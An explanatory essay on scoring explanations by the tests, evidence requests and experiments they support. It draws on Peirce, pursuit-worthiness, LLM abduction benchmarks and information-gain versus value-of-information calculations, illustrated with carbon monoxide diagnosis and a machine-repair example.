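# Judging explanations by the tests, evidence requests and experiments they support

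## What it means to judge an explanation by the next step

Action-oriented evaluation scores an explanation by what it contributes to the next test, evidence request, experiment or repair, as well as by how believable it is or whether it matches a known answer. Researchers proposed it in 2026 for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but it applies just as well to a doctor's or an engineer's explanation.

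Suppose two people from the same house come to a clinic in winter with headaches, nausea and weakness. They may have caught the same virus, or a faulty heater may be filling the house with carbon monoxide, which they can't see or smell. Either explanation accounts for the symptoms and for both people falling ill at once. O'Malley and O'Malley, in *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, a chapter of the Merck Manual, write that many mild poisonings are mistaken for viral illness. More serious poisonings can look similar. Velasquez, Patchana and colleagues (2017), in *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, describe a man in his thirties who reached an emergency department after three days of headache, fatigue, flu-like symptoms and changes in mental status. He had spent those days working on vehicles in his garage.

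A doctor who suspects carbon monoxide can order a venous blood test for carboxyhemoglobin, which is hemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide instead of oxygen. The doctor also knows not to rely on a clip-on pulse oximeter, which O'Malley and O'Malley explain cannot distinguish carboxyhemoglobin from normal hemoglobin and so gives a falsely high oxygen reading. Suspecting a virus leads to no comparable step. Most people with flu symptoms need no test because the result usually leaves their treatment unchanged, according to advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) carried by CBS News. A high carboxyhemoglobin level would count heavily against a virus as the whole explanation, but a doctor who has thought only of a virus has no reason to order the test.

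### Hypotheses and plausibility

The doctor in this example is reasoning by abduction, which means going from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) set out the logical form of abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be unsurprising, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Suspicion is weaker than belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* discusses a contested reading on which Peirce meant abduction to pick out hypotheses that deserve investigation.

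A hypothesis is a candidate explanation that the investigator has not yet accepted. Its plausibility is how credible it appears on the evidence already in hand, so it can change while the hypothesis stays the same. If the doctor learns that neither patient has a fever, carbon monoxide becomes more plausible relative to the virus. The CDC's *Clinical Guidance for Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Following Disasters and Severe Weather* lists the absence of fever, along with several people having similar complaints, among the situations that should raise suspicion of carbon monoxide poisoning.

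Writers disagree about how much of this process the word "abduction" covers. Most philosophers now use it for the step of justifying a hypothesis, also called inference to the best explanation. The best explanation is the one that does best overall on virtues such as simplicity, generality and coherence with established theories, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) warns that these virtues are not particularly well understood. *From Reasoning to Learning*, He and Chen's 2025 survey of how language models discover hypotheses, instead reserves the word for forming hypotheses. Someone who comes home to a wet floor and thinks of a leaking pipe or a spilled drink is doing abduction in this sense. He and Chen call the later step, checking more evidence to find out which it was, induction.

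*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, calls both activities abduction but treats them as separate stages. In hypothesis generation the reasoner produces candidates, and in hypothesis selection it compares them and picks the best. In the survey's test on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, GPT-5.4 placed the correct disease among its top three 98.7% of the time when it had a list of diagnoses to rank, but only 63.0% of the time when it had to come up with the diagnoses itself. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the open-ended version required a strict match between disease names. A model that is excellent at ranking may therefore still fail to think of carbon monoxide poisoning, and then it will not ask for the blood test.

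In explainable AI, an explanation is an account of why a system produced its output, whereas in abduction it is a claim about the patient, the crime or the crashed server. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an explainable AI paper, draws a related distinction between "actionable" explanations, which give users relevant information for choosing what to do, and "placebic" ones, which do not. It predicts that users will find both kinds about equally satisfying but perform better with the actionable kind. Whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects its internal computation is a separate question, and the explanation "carbon monoxide from the heater" points to the same blood test either way.

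### How researchers usually score explanations

Most scoring methods compare the model's hypothesis with an answer already known to the builders of the benchmark, the fixed set of problems used to compare systems. In the simplest kind, the model chooses among options. In ART, a widely used benchmark of everyday reasoning, the model picks the hypothesis that better connects two observations, and the score is the share of correct choices. In formal logic problems, a program can check whether the premise the model supplied makes the conclusion derivable.

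Free-text explanations are harder to score because several different answers may be reasonable. One common approach measures how closely the model's wording or meaning resembles a reference explanation written by a person. In another, people or a second language model judge which of two explanations is better. The two approaches can rank models differently. On ART, GPT-4o came first on all three of the survey's similarity measures. But when a judge compared each model's explanation with the human-written one, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4 tied for first, each winning 71.3% of the time, while GPT-4o won 67.6%.

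Evaluators can also rate an explanation directly, without a reference answer, for coherence, simplicity or plausibility. Raters in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used a five-point plausibility scale: "impossible", "technically possible", "plausible", "likely" and "very likely".

A newer method goes partway from judging a hypothesis's text to judging its consequences. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), the evaluator holds back a set of comparisons between two experimental conditions. A separate language model receives the hypothesis and descriptions of the conditions, but not the original observations or the answers, and assigns a probability to each possible direction of change in the measured response. A fixed program then computes how often the most probable direction is correct and the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct direction.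 The second measure penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. Someone could use these scores to find hypotheses that predict well. But because the evaluator has already chosen the comparisons, the scores don't show whether a hypothesis would have helped a scientist decide which experiment to run.

The same gap appears in clinical diagnosis. Answer matching gives full marks to "carbon monoxide poisoning", even if the model would have relied on the pulse oximeter, but may give none to "probably a virus, but ask about the heater and take blood now". The patients would be safer with the model that gave the second answer.

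### Who controls the evidence

Whether a test can detect this difference depends partly on how the evidence reaches the model. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of abductive benchmarks, distinguishes three arrangements. In static delivery, the model gets all its evidence at the start, though that evidence may be incomplete. In passive delivery, evidence arrives in a fixed order, and the model can revise its hypothesis as it arrives but cannot influence what comes next. In interactive delivery, the model's questions or actions determine what evidence it sees.

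For the two patients, a static test would be a written case file that already includes the carboxyhemoglobin level. A passive test would reveal the symptoms, then the temperature, then the carboxyhemoglobin level, and the model would name its favored diagnosis after each. An interactive test is the only one in which the model could miss the carboxyhemoglobin level by not asking for it.

Scores can change a great deal when a model has to gather the evidence itself. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the correct diagnosis first in 69% of cases when it had the complete clinical information, and in 35% when it had to gather the information by examination. Models have improved since then, so these figures are out of date, but the size of the drop for the same model means that a high score with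 complete information is weak evidence of how a model will do when it has to find the information itself.

### The proposal and its three criteria

The April 2026 survey criticizes most abductive benchmarks for reducing abduction to a single prediction from a fixed body of evidence. Even a benchmark task based on a long detective story ends in one multiple-choice answer. The survey argues that abduction matters in practice largely because explanations guide what people do next, and that evaluation should take this into account. In its examples, a medical hypothesis should support the right diagnostic test, a legal or investigative hypothesis should support the right request for evidence, and a scientific hypothesis should lead to the right experiment. A debugging hypothesis should help the programmer locate the fault or patch it.

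Salimi and colleagues then name three things to measure in addition to plausibility:

- **Narrowing the hypothesis space.** Does the explanation help rule out competing hypotheses, so that fewer serious candidates remain?
- **Supporting the next decision.** Does it help the person or system that has to act now to choose well?
- **Improving later task success.** Does the work end better, with a correct diagnosis, say, or a program that runs?

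The survey states each criterion in a few words, and the questions above are a natural way to read them. It suggests the approach for future research but does not build it, and its own experiments all use static benchmarks. The survey gives no formula for any criterion, no rule for combining them, and no explanation of how an evaluator should establish which next test or evidence request is the "right" one. That may be fairly easy in debugging, where a patch either makes the program pass its tests or doesn't. It looks much harder in a criminal investigation, where several lines of inquiry could be sensible and nobody may ever learn the truth.

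The authors suggest where some of the problems could come from. Proofs, records of program execution and scientific simulations already contain chains of dependence, in which premises *P* and rules *R* lead to a conclusion *C*. A benchmark builder can hide *P*, or part of the chain, and ask the model for premises that would make *C* intelligible under the same rules. This gives the builder a known structure to score against. It doesn't by itself give the model anything to do next, so the authors treat richer problems and action-oriented scoring as separate needs.

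The proposal defines abduction at the level of a single explanatory step, rather than redefining it as a process of repeated testing. It allows for other kinds of steps in a longer investigation, such as looking things up, deducing consequences or selecting an action. This keeps the definition simple but creates a problem for the third criterion, since an investigation's success may be due to the explanation or to some other step.

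### When the criteria disagree

An explanation can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Take a patient with ordinary flu symptoms and a doctor who suspects influenza in particular. A flu test would help separate influenza from other infections, so the explanation does well on narrowing. If the treatment is the same either way, as the CDC advice suggests it usually is, the test contributes nothing to the decision. (The same advice makes exceptions, for instance for some patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, so the value of the test depends on who the patient is.)

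An explanation can also support a decision before it rules anything out. In *Diagnosing Poisoning* (2015), Public Health England instructed doctors who strongly suspect carbon monoxide poisoning to take a blood sample but not to wait for the result before contacting the gas emergency service. At that point the suspicion hasn't eliminated any other diagnosis, but it already supports the most urgent decision, because checking a heater that turns out to be safe takes little effort and leaving a dangerous one running could kill someone.

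Narrowing the list of possible explanations can even lead a doctor away from the right one. O'Malley and O'Malley give carboxyhemoglobin a half-life of about four and a half hours in a person breathing ordinary air. A smoker whose level reached 20% would therefore be down to roughly 5% after nine hours away from the heater. The CDC treats levels above 9% as strong support for poisoning in smokers, so this result looks reassuring. A doctor who forgets the delay will wrongly drop poisoning as a serious candidate and become more confident in the virus. An evaluator who measured only how far the doctor's uncertainty had fallen would count this as progress.

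Experiments with language models show a similar but incomplete separation. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) measured the expected information gain of models' questions, which is the average reduction in uncertainty that a question should bring. More informative questions generally went with better final accuracy. Still, models whose questions were about equally informative differed substantially in accuracy, which the paper attributes partly to how well each model used the replies.

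*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for interactive diagnosis, averaged over five datasets. Models that collected more information tended to diagnose better, but the GPT-5 models did well with limited information, while the Qwen2.5 models collected it effectively and then diagnosed poorly. A single combined score could rate two such models equally, even though one needs to get better at collecting information and the other at using it. The chemistry benchmark in *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting the accuracy of the final identification separately from the uncertainty left among the candidates.

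## Why plausibility is not enough, and the objections

The argument for scoring explanations by the next step has four premises, and none of them is specific to language models:

1. Several hypotheses usually fit the evidence in hand.
2. Plausibility ranks those hypotheses only on that evidence.
3. An investigator also has to choose what to do next.
4. The hypothesis most worth testing need not be the most probable one.

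If these are true, ranking explanations by plausibility leaves out something investigators need, and an evaluator who scores only plausibility will miss it too.

### Several hypotheses usually fit

When evidence fits more than one hypothesis, philosophers call this underdetermination. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it happens with hypotheses written by language models. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turned inputs into outputs, such as one list of numbers into another, and the model saw between one and four examples. The model had to state a rule in a sentence and write it as a short Python program, so that a computer could check it. It then saw its earlier rules and had to find a new one that worked on a different principle. This continued until the model had produced three rules that didn't run, contradicted an example, or repeated at least 80% of the predictions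 of earlier rules.

Nine models working on 1,500 problems wrote 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 (about 35%) fitted every example the models had seen. He and colleagues checked these against one to four hidden examples. The pass rate fell as they added hidden examples, but a "nontrivial fraction" of the hypotheses passed all four.

The hypotheses that passed still disagreed with one another. In ACRE, one of the four puzzle sets, the task is to work out which combinations of colored objects switch a device on. The hypotheses that had passed four hidden examples there made an average of about 1.5 distinct predictions per input across some 7,000 possible inputs. Since the device can only be on or off, they must have disagreed about roughly half of the inputs. Each of those inputs would make a discriminating test, one whose expected result depends on which hypothesis is true.

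He and colleagues estimate that a benchmark with one correct answer per problem marks around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. A rule counts as plausible here if it fits the examples, however contrived it is, and four examples are very little evidence. The hypotheses disagreed less when the models had seen more examples at the start, so an investigation with much more evidence would presumably leave fewer serious candidates than these puzzles did. However, the count includes only the rivals that nine models generated. Some of those models were small and all are now old, so a better generator would find more. The premise looks safe for early-stage investigations, when the choice of a next step matters most.

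### Belief and pursuit

Plausibility is backward-looking almost by definition. *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, a short book on the subject, describes abduction as evaluating theories by how well they would explain the available evidence. That evaluation does not depend on which tests exist or how hard they are to run. A doctor should be equally confident that the two patients from the house with the faulty heater have a virus whether the carbon monoxide test takes ten minutes or requires a helicopter flight to another hospital.

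In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan treated the choice of what to do next as a subject of its own, and distinguished two contexts in which scientists appraise theories (Fischer 2025, *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*). In the context of acceptance they choose a theory to treat as if it were true, as when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. In the context of pursuit they choose a theory to work on, often one that deserves less belief than its rivals. Laudan needed the distinction to explain how new theories get started. A new theory has little support, and if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, nobody would do the work that could make a new one the best supported. His criterion for pursuit was the rate of progress, so a research tradition that has solved few problems can be worth joining if it is now solving them faster than its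 competitors.

### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce had already approached the same choice by considering how much work testing takes. Peirce (1901) wrote in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* that disproving a single hypothesis can take the whole working lives of several able people, and that in physics the number of possible hypotheses is sometimes infinite. Investigators therefore have to use their effort sparingly. Peirce's rule was to start with the admissible hypothesis that seems simplest to the human mind. He argued that people have an instinct for guessing correctly about mechanical forces and about how other people think and feel. He also argued that investigators can quickly work out what a simple hypothesis predicts and check it, so they can discard a wrong one with little effort.

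The fourth premise comes from the reason about expense, which would hold even if simple hypotheses were no more likely to be true. Peirce meant expense broadly, and his theory of economy covered "money, time, thought, and energy". Rescher (1976) argues in *Peirce and the Economy of Research* that this theory was central to Peirce's whole analysis of scientific method.

The discovery of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, illustrates such an economy. Mohammadian describes it in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, a paper on interpreting Peirce. In 1964 and 1965 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson kept detecting a signal, equivalent to a temperature of about four degrees above absolute zero, from parts of the sky that should have been dark. They pointed the antenna at nearby New York City and found that it wasn't a strong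 enough source. Pigeons had nested in the antenna, so they removed the birds and washed away the droppings. To rule out a recent atomic test, they had to observe for a long period to see whether the signal faded. All three hypotheses were false. Penzias and Wilson then heard by chance that Robert Dicke's team had predicted radiation of about this temperature as a remnant of the Big Bang.

Mohammadian thinks the New York hypothesis was the best to test first because it was the easiest and cheapest to test. The example fits Peirce's rule, but cost may not have been the only reason for the order, since a large city may also have seemed a likely source of radio noise.

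Being easy to test isn't enough either. Peirce joked that a physicist with a strange result might wonder whether the dowager empress of China had pronounced some mystical word a year earlier. Such hypotheses are endless, and many would be easy to test. Peirce accepted that, on many questions, people would do better to give up looking for the truth unless they could trust themselves to guess right before trying very many hypotheses. So researchers need some judgment of plausibility before they can choose hypotheses by how easy they are to test.

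### Pursuit-worthiness

Philosophers now use the term pursuit-worthiness for how much a hypothesis deserves investigation, as distinct from belief. McKaughan (2008), in *From ugly duckling to Swan*, argues that Peirce's abductive reasoning leads to judgments about which theories are more worth pursuing than others, and that these judgments "can be thoroughly disconnected from assessments of truth-value". McKaughan acknowledges that Peirce used the word "abduction" inconsistently, sometimes to mean inventing a hypothesis or justifying belief in one.

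Nyrup (2014), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, turns the reading of Peirce into a general claim about explanation. If a hypothesis would explain the facts well, that is first and foremost a reason to pursue it. The reasoning has a decision-theoretic form, which Fischer summarizes: weight what an investigation could teach by the chance that it succeeds, then set the result against the cost. In the simplest case this gives

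pursuit value = *p* × *G* − *C*

where *G* is the size of the gain in knowledge, *p* is the probability of achieving it, and *C* is the cost in the same units. A hypothesis with a low probability can come out on top if *G* is large or *C* is small. Note that *p* is the chance that the investigation pays off, which may be much higher than the chance that the hypothesis is true. Ruling out carbon monoxide is worth something to the doctor even if the patients turn out to have a virus.

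The formula also lets explanatory quality count toward *G* instead of *p*, because an explanation that would make sense of a great deal is worth more to establish. Nyrup therefore doesn't have to show that better explanations are more likely to be true. The difficulty becomes finding common units. Fischer admits that scientists have very limited guidance for comparing one gain in knowledge with another, and subtracting a cost in dollars from a gain in knowledge is harder still. Medicine should be an easier case, because a test's benefits and harms can both be stated in terms of the patient's health. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, treats medical diagnosis as Peircean abduction and finds the strategic side of the reasoning particularly important there.

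Mohammadian accepts that pursuit-worthiness is part of abduction but denies that it is all of it. Peirce wrote that abduction is the only kind of inference that starts a new idea, and ranking hypotheses does not produce new ones. Peirce also thought that finding the laws of nature took a Galileo or a Kepler, whereas anyone of normal intelligence could learn to rank a list by cost. The logical form that Peirce gave for abduction also doesn't mention economy. A hypothesis fits that form if it would account for the surprising fact, even if it isn't worth investigating. For example, the hypothesis that somebody will pay a philosopher a million dollars for a paper would account for the philosopher's writing it, but it isn't worth pursuing.

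Reading abduction as only the generation of hypotheses also has a problem. Peirce insisted that abduction is an inference, but he held that inference is deliberate and that generating hypotheses is instinctive. To solve this, Mohammadian proposes a "Unified Interpretation" in which instinct first produces a few plausible hypotheses and the reasoner then deliberately ranks them by economy. The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, likewise treats abduction as both generating hypotheses and selecting some for scrutiny.

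For someone building an evaluation, the disagreement is about what to leave to the model. If abduction includes generating hypotheses, an evaluator who supplies a list of them and asks which to test first measures only half of the skill. That half may well be the easier one, since GPT-5.4 did much better on medical cases when it had a list of diagnoses to rank.

### From hypotheses to experiments

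Choosing a hypothesis to pursue doesn't determine how to pursue it. A doctor who suspects carbon monoxide poisoning can still make the mistake of using a pulse oximeter instead of a blood test. Fischer therefore argues that experiments need their own appraisal, covering their likely gain, chance of success and cost. Several experiments can usually address the same research question, and one piece of equipment can serve several questions. A successful facility can also lead to questions that nobody had asked before.

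Particle physicists already make such appraisals in detail. A task force in a US planning exercise compared 25 proposals for future colliders but said little about which questions each would answer. It used collision energy and luminosity, which determines how many collisions a machine produces, as proxies for the gain in knowledge. It also scored each proposal's critical technologies for risk and readiness, and estimated costs with a 30-parameter model.

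One of the proposals, Europe's Future Circular Collider, would have a tunnel about 91 kilometers around and a program lasting some 70 years. Critics object that it has no clear hypothesis to test. Fischer replies that exploration can be worth pursuing without one, provided there is some reason to expect interesting results and the equipment is versatile enough to follow them up. Fischer doesn't conclude that physicists should build the collider, and points out that such a long program would commit money before anyone knows what questions discoveries made in the meantime will raise.

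*Pursuitworthy Experiments* (Fischer, 2026) proposes some general signs that an experiment is worth doing. A clear signal, precision, direct observation and sensitivity to a wide range of conditions suggest that we will learn more from it. Simplicity and continuity with existing practice suggest that it will cost less. These virtues can conflict. For example, the muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, measured one property of one particle with unprecedented precision but has no other use.

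Pursuit-worthiness is also hard to compare across distant fields. Penning traps are simpler and cheaper than large colliders, but Fischer thinks it would be a mistake to call them more pursuit-worthy for that reason, because they do different things. Two experiments in widely separated fields may not be meaningfully comparable at all. An evaluator should therefore be wary of averaging scores across fields. Ranking the possible next steps within one medical case is much safer than putting medicine, physics and debugging on a single scale.

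### Inference to the best explanation

The main alternative to judging explanations by the tests they support is to treat explanatory quality as a reason to believe. Gilbert Harman named this view "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he describes inferring that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other. Peter Lipton later distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if true, and argued that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. This view goes well beyond Peirce. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, finds no reference to a best explanation in Peirce's writings on abduction.

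Philosophers disagree about whether explanatory quality is a reliable guide to truth. Bas van Fraassen denies that it is a reason to think a hypothesis true, and Lange lists Peter Achinstein, Wesley Salmon and Elliott Sober as agreeing. Lange himself argues that it can be a separate reason for belief, even on the Bayesian account, which represents belief by probabilities. Other considerations can override this reason, and it may raise a hypothesis's standing without making it acceptable. He et al. raise the practical objection that inference to the best explanation never specifies what "best" means, so benchmark builders who rely on it end up choosing a single correct answer according to their annotators' taste.

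The argument for action-oriented evaluation holds whether Lange or van Fraassen is right. If Lange is right, the better explanation is more probable, and that probability should inform the choice of test; if van Fraassen is right, it may still be more valuable to establish. The doctor can't learn from either position that the pulse oximeter gives a falsely high reading.

### A true explanation may support no available test

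Experiments are scarce in string theory and parts of cosmology, and Fischer suggests that this scarcity often makes the question of which theories to pursue so pressing. A theory in one of these fields could be true and still suggest no experiment that can be run today. The same problem arises with the smoker whose carboxyhemoglobin has fallen to a reassuring level after nine hours away from the heater. Carbon monoxide is still the right explanation, but an evaluator who considered only what the blood test could add would score that explanation poorly.

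Part of the answer is to count more kinds of action as next steps. The doctor can still have somebody check the heater. Physicists who lack an instrument can work on building one, as they have been doing since the 1990s with plans for a gravitational wave detector in space. The current version of that project is LISA. According to Fischer, it became considerably more worth pursuing because ground-based detectors found gravitational waves in 2015 and because LISA Pathfinder, a mission to test the technology, succeeded.

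Some true explanations don't support any feasible test, evidence request or experiment, and a low score is correct for them. The score would be unfair only if the evaluator treated it as a judgment of whether the explanation is true, or compared it with scores from cases where good tests were available. It is fairer to compare the step an explanation supports with the best step anyone could have taken in the same situation.

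### A false explanation may lead to a useful test

Suppose the patients' landlord wrongly suspects a gas leak and calls the gas emergency service, whose engineer finds the faulty heater. The landlord's explanation was wrong, but the call may have saved two lives. AI agents also sometimes repair systems they have misdiagnosed. An evaluation that gives high marks in such cases seems to reward wrong explanations.

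Whether a false hypothesis deserves credit for a useful result depends on how much of the benefit was foreseeable. Inspecting the gas appliances was a sensible response to what the landlord knew, and it had a fair chance of turning up some fault. A landlord who called the engineer because of a horoscope would have got the same result by luck. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by scoring each step on what it could be expected to achieve before anyone knew the result. On that basis the New York hypothesis deserves credit although it was false, since turning the antenna was enough to rule it out. Withholding credit from every false hypothesis would penalize investigators for not knowing the answer in advance.

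One weakness of scoring expectations is that important discoveries are often unexpected. Fischer's examples include the microwave background, X-rays and the discovery that muons can catalyze nuclear reactions. Fischer answers that scientists can plan in ways that make surprises more likely, as with Penzias and Wilson's antenna, which was sensitive to many kinds of radiation. But Fischer also cites the philosopher Chris Haufe's argument that funding agencies favor hypothesis testing because they can assess its risks and significance more easily. Even when scientists plan for surprises, people who score next steps will be tempted to do the same, because a precise hypothesis with one obvious test is much easier to score than a suggestion to explore.

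### Understanding has value apart from action

People also want explanations that they will never act on. They learned something about the origin of the universe from the microwave background, and that knowledge would have been worth having even if no further experiment had followed. A patient with flu may reasonably want to know what is wrong even though the diagnosis won't change the treatment.

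A defender of the approach can count understanding as a gain. Fischer does this by including new theories, models and discoveries among the things that make an experiment worthwhile, even if nobody puts them to practical use. A test that only satisfies curiosity can therefore score highly.

This accounts for the understanding that an explanation leads to, but not the understanding it already provides. When no tests or decisions remain, a good explanation is still better than a bad one, even though neither helps with a next step. For example, a next-step score would be of little use in judging a physics textbook. It seems right to concede this. Salimi and colleagues offered their three criteria as additions to plausibility, and their conclusion asks for benchmarks that test how models generate and select explanations as well as what follows from them.

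### What the argument establishes

These objections are compatible with a modest claim, that an explanation's usefulness for the next step is distinct from its truth and its plausibility. Usefulness depends partly on plausibility, since the value of a test depends partly on how probable the hypotheses are. But it also depends on equipment, prices and deadlines, which can change while the evidence stays the same. If the clinic buys a machine that measures carboxyhemoglobin on the spot, the carbon monoxide hypothesis becomes more worth testing even though its probability hasn't changed.

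The other two are still worth scoring. The doctor needs a sense of what is plausible to decide which possibilities to take seriously. And if the doctor orders the right blood test but misreads the result, the patients may go home to the same heater.

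## Putting a number on the next step

Nyrup's formula for pursuit value includes a gain in knowledge, *G*, but doesn't specify how to measure it. One measure is how much an investigator can expect a test to reduce their uncertainty, in bits. Another is how much they can expect the test to improve their final decision. These measures often agree, but they can rank the same two tests in opposite orders.

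### Entropy and expected information gain

Both measures start from a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. The probabilities that an evaluator uses for scoring are called the reference belief, and if they are wrong, the scores will be too. Entropy measures how uncertain that belief is:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*h*) log₂ *p*(*h*)

Here *h* is one of the hypotheses, *p*(*h*) is its probability, and Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. Entropy is measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. A doctor who assigns a probability of 90% to a virus and 10% to carbon monoxide has 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

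Now suppose a test *t* can give several results. For each result *r*, the evaluator needs *p*(*r*|*h*), the probability of seeing *r* if *h* is true. Adding up *p*(*h*) × *p*(*r*|*h*) over the hypotheses gives *p*(*r*), the overall probability of that result. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability of each hypothesis:

*p*(*h*|*r*) = *p*(*h*) × *p*(*r*|*h*) / *p*(*r*)

If *H*ᵣ is the entropy of these updated probabilities, the expected information gain of the test is

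EIG(*t*) = *H* − Σ *p*(*r*) *H*ᵣ

where the sum runs over the possible results. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived a measure of this kind from Claude Shannon's information theory. Lindley applied it to experiments meant to produce knowledge about the world rather than to settle a decision.

A useful test result can make the doctor less certain. If a result makes carbon monoxide as likely as the virus, the doctor's uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though the result may save the patients' lives. The expected gain is the average reduction in uncertainty over all possible results, which can't be negative, so a good test can still score well when one of its possible results would raise uncertainty.

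The formula also assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, but patients can have several conditions at once. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing co-occurring conditions through conversation, therefore adds up a separate yes-or-no entropy for each condition. It estimates the probability of each condition by taking the training records that match every answer so far and calculating the share with that condition. If fewer than 30 records match, it treats the gain as unavailable rather than zero. Where no such records exist, a language model can estimate the probabilities, but this has its own risks.

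### The value of information

Bits ignore what anyone will do with the answer. To take that into account, let *d* be a possible decision and *L*(*d*,*h*) the loss from making it when *h* is true. The value of information is

VOI(*t*) = min Σ *p*(*h*) *L*(*d*,*h*) − Σ *p*(*r*) [min Σ *p*(*h*|*r*) *L*(*d*,*h*)]

Each "min" picks the decision with the lowest expected loss, and the sum after it runs over the hypotheses. The part before the minus sign is the expected loss from deciding now, and the part after it is the expected loss from deciding after seeing the result. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives the formula in essentially this form and cites Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* for the aim of gathering data to make effective decisions.

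A test has no value in this sense if the investigator would make the same decision whatever the result, as is usually the case with a flu test.

Even a fact that lowers profit may not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of planning tasks in which some facts are missing from the records. In one task, the planner chooses a blend of ingredients for candy. The true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend is best at either price, so a planner who doesn't ask loses nothing. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

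### Three faults and two tests

Suppose a machine has stopped because of one of three faults. Fault A has a probability of 0.5, B has 0.3 and C has 0.2. The same repair fixes A and B, while C needs a different one, and the engineer has time for only one repair before the next shift. Making the A/B repair when the fault is C loses 10 hours of production, and making the C repair when the fault is A or B loses 5 hours. The right repair loses no extra production.

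Two tests are available, and neither makes errors. Test 1 shows whether the fault is A, and test 2 shows whether it is C.

The engineer starts with 1.485 bits of uncertainty. Half the time, test 1 shows that the fault is A, and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time, it leaves B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, which is 0.971 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.485 bits, so test 1 reduces uncertainty by 1.00 bit on average. Test 2 finds C 20% of the time. Otherwise it leaves A at 0.625 and B at 0.375, which is 0.954 bits. The average remaining is 0.8 × 0.954 = 0.764 bits, so test 2 reduces uncertainty by 0.72 bits on average.

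Calculating the decision value starts with what the engineer would do without a test. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours for the A/B repair and 0.8 × 5 = 4 hours for the C repair, so the engineer would make the A/B repair.

If test 1 shows that the fault is A, the engineer makes the A/B repair and loses nothing. If it rules out A, the A/B repair has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 hours and the C repair 0.6 × 5 = 3 hours, so the engineer switches to the C repair. The average loss with test 1 is therefore 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 hours, half an hour less than with no test. With test 2 the engineer always makes the right repair, which saves the full 2 hours.

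| | Test 1: is it A? | Test 2: is it C? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Expected loss after the test | 1.5 hours | 0 hours |
| Value of information | 0.5 hours | 2.0 hours |

Test 2 is less informative than test 1 but worth four times as much. Much of the information from test 1 is about whether the fault is A or B, which doesn't affect the repair. An engineer who had thought only of A, the most plausible fault, would naturally check for A, but the reason to run test 2 is C, the least probable of the three.

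This result doesn't depend on test 2 being perfect. If it gave the wrong answer one time in ten, it would yield only 0.36 bits. False alarms would waste an average of 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 hours and missed cases 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 hours, so the test's value would still be 1.4 hours.

An evaluator who wants to keep using bits can treat A and B as a single hypothesis, since they lead to the same repair. Test 1 then yields only 0.24 bits, while test 2 still yields 0.72. Golovin and colleagues group hypotheses by decision in this way. The grouping ranks the tests correctly here, although it still treats the 10-hour and 5-hour mistakes as equally bad.

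### Test costs and treatment thresholds

The value of information leaves out what the test costs, so the evaluator has to subtract that:

*V*(*t*) = VOI(*t*) − *c*(*t*)

where *c*(*t*) is the cost in the same units as the losses. If test 1 takes six minutes (0.1 hours) and test 2 takes an hour, their net values are 0.4 and 1.0 hours. Test 2 remains the better single test unless it takes at least an hour and a half longer than test 1.

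When the next step is a question to a person, it uses that person's time and patience. The formula in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts one penalty for asking and another for answering. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used a similar calculation to decide when language model agents should question a user and when they should act. They tried it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It consistently matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when the penalty for asking was high.

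For a choice between two treatments, much of the calculation reduces to one number. The engineer should switch to the C repair when the probability of C is high enough for the two expected losses to be equal. That happens when 10*p* = 5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5 / (5 + 10) = 1/3. More generally,

treatment threshold = loss from treating wrongly / (loss from treating wrongly + loss from missing the condition)

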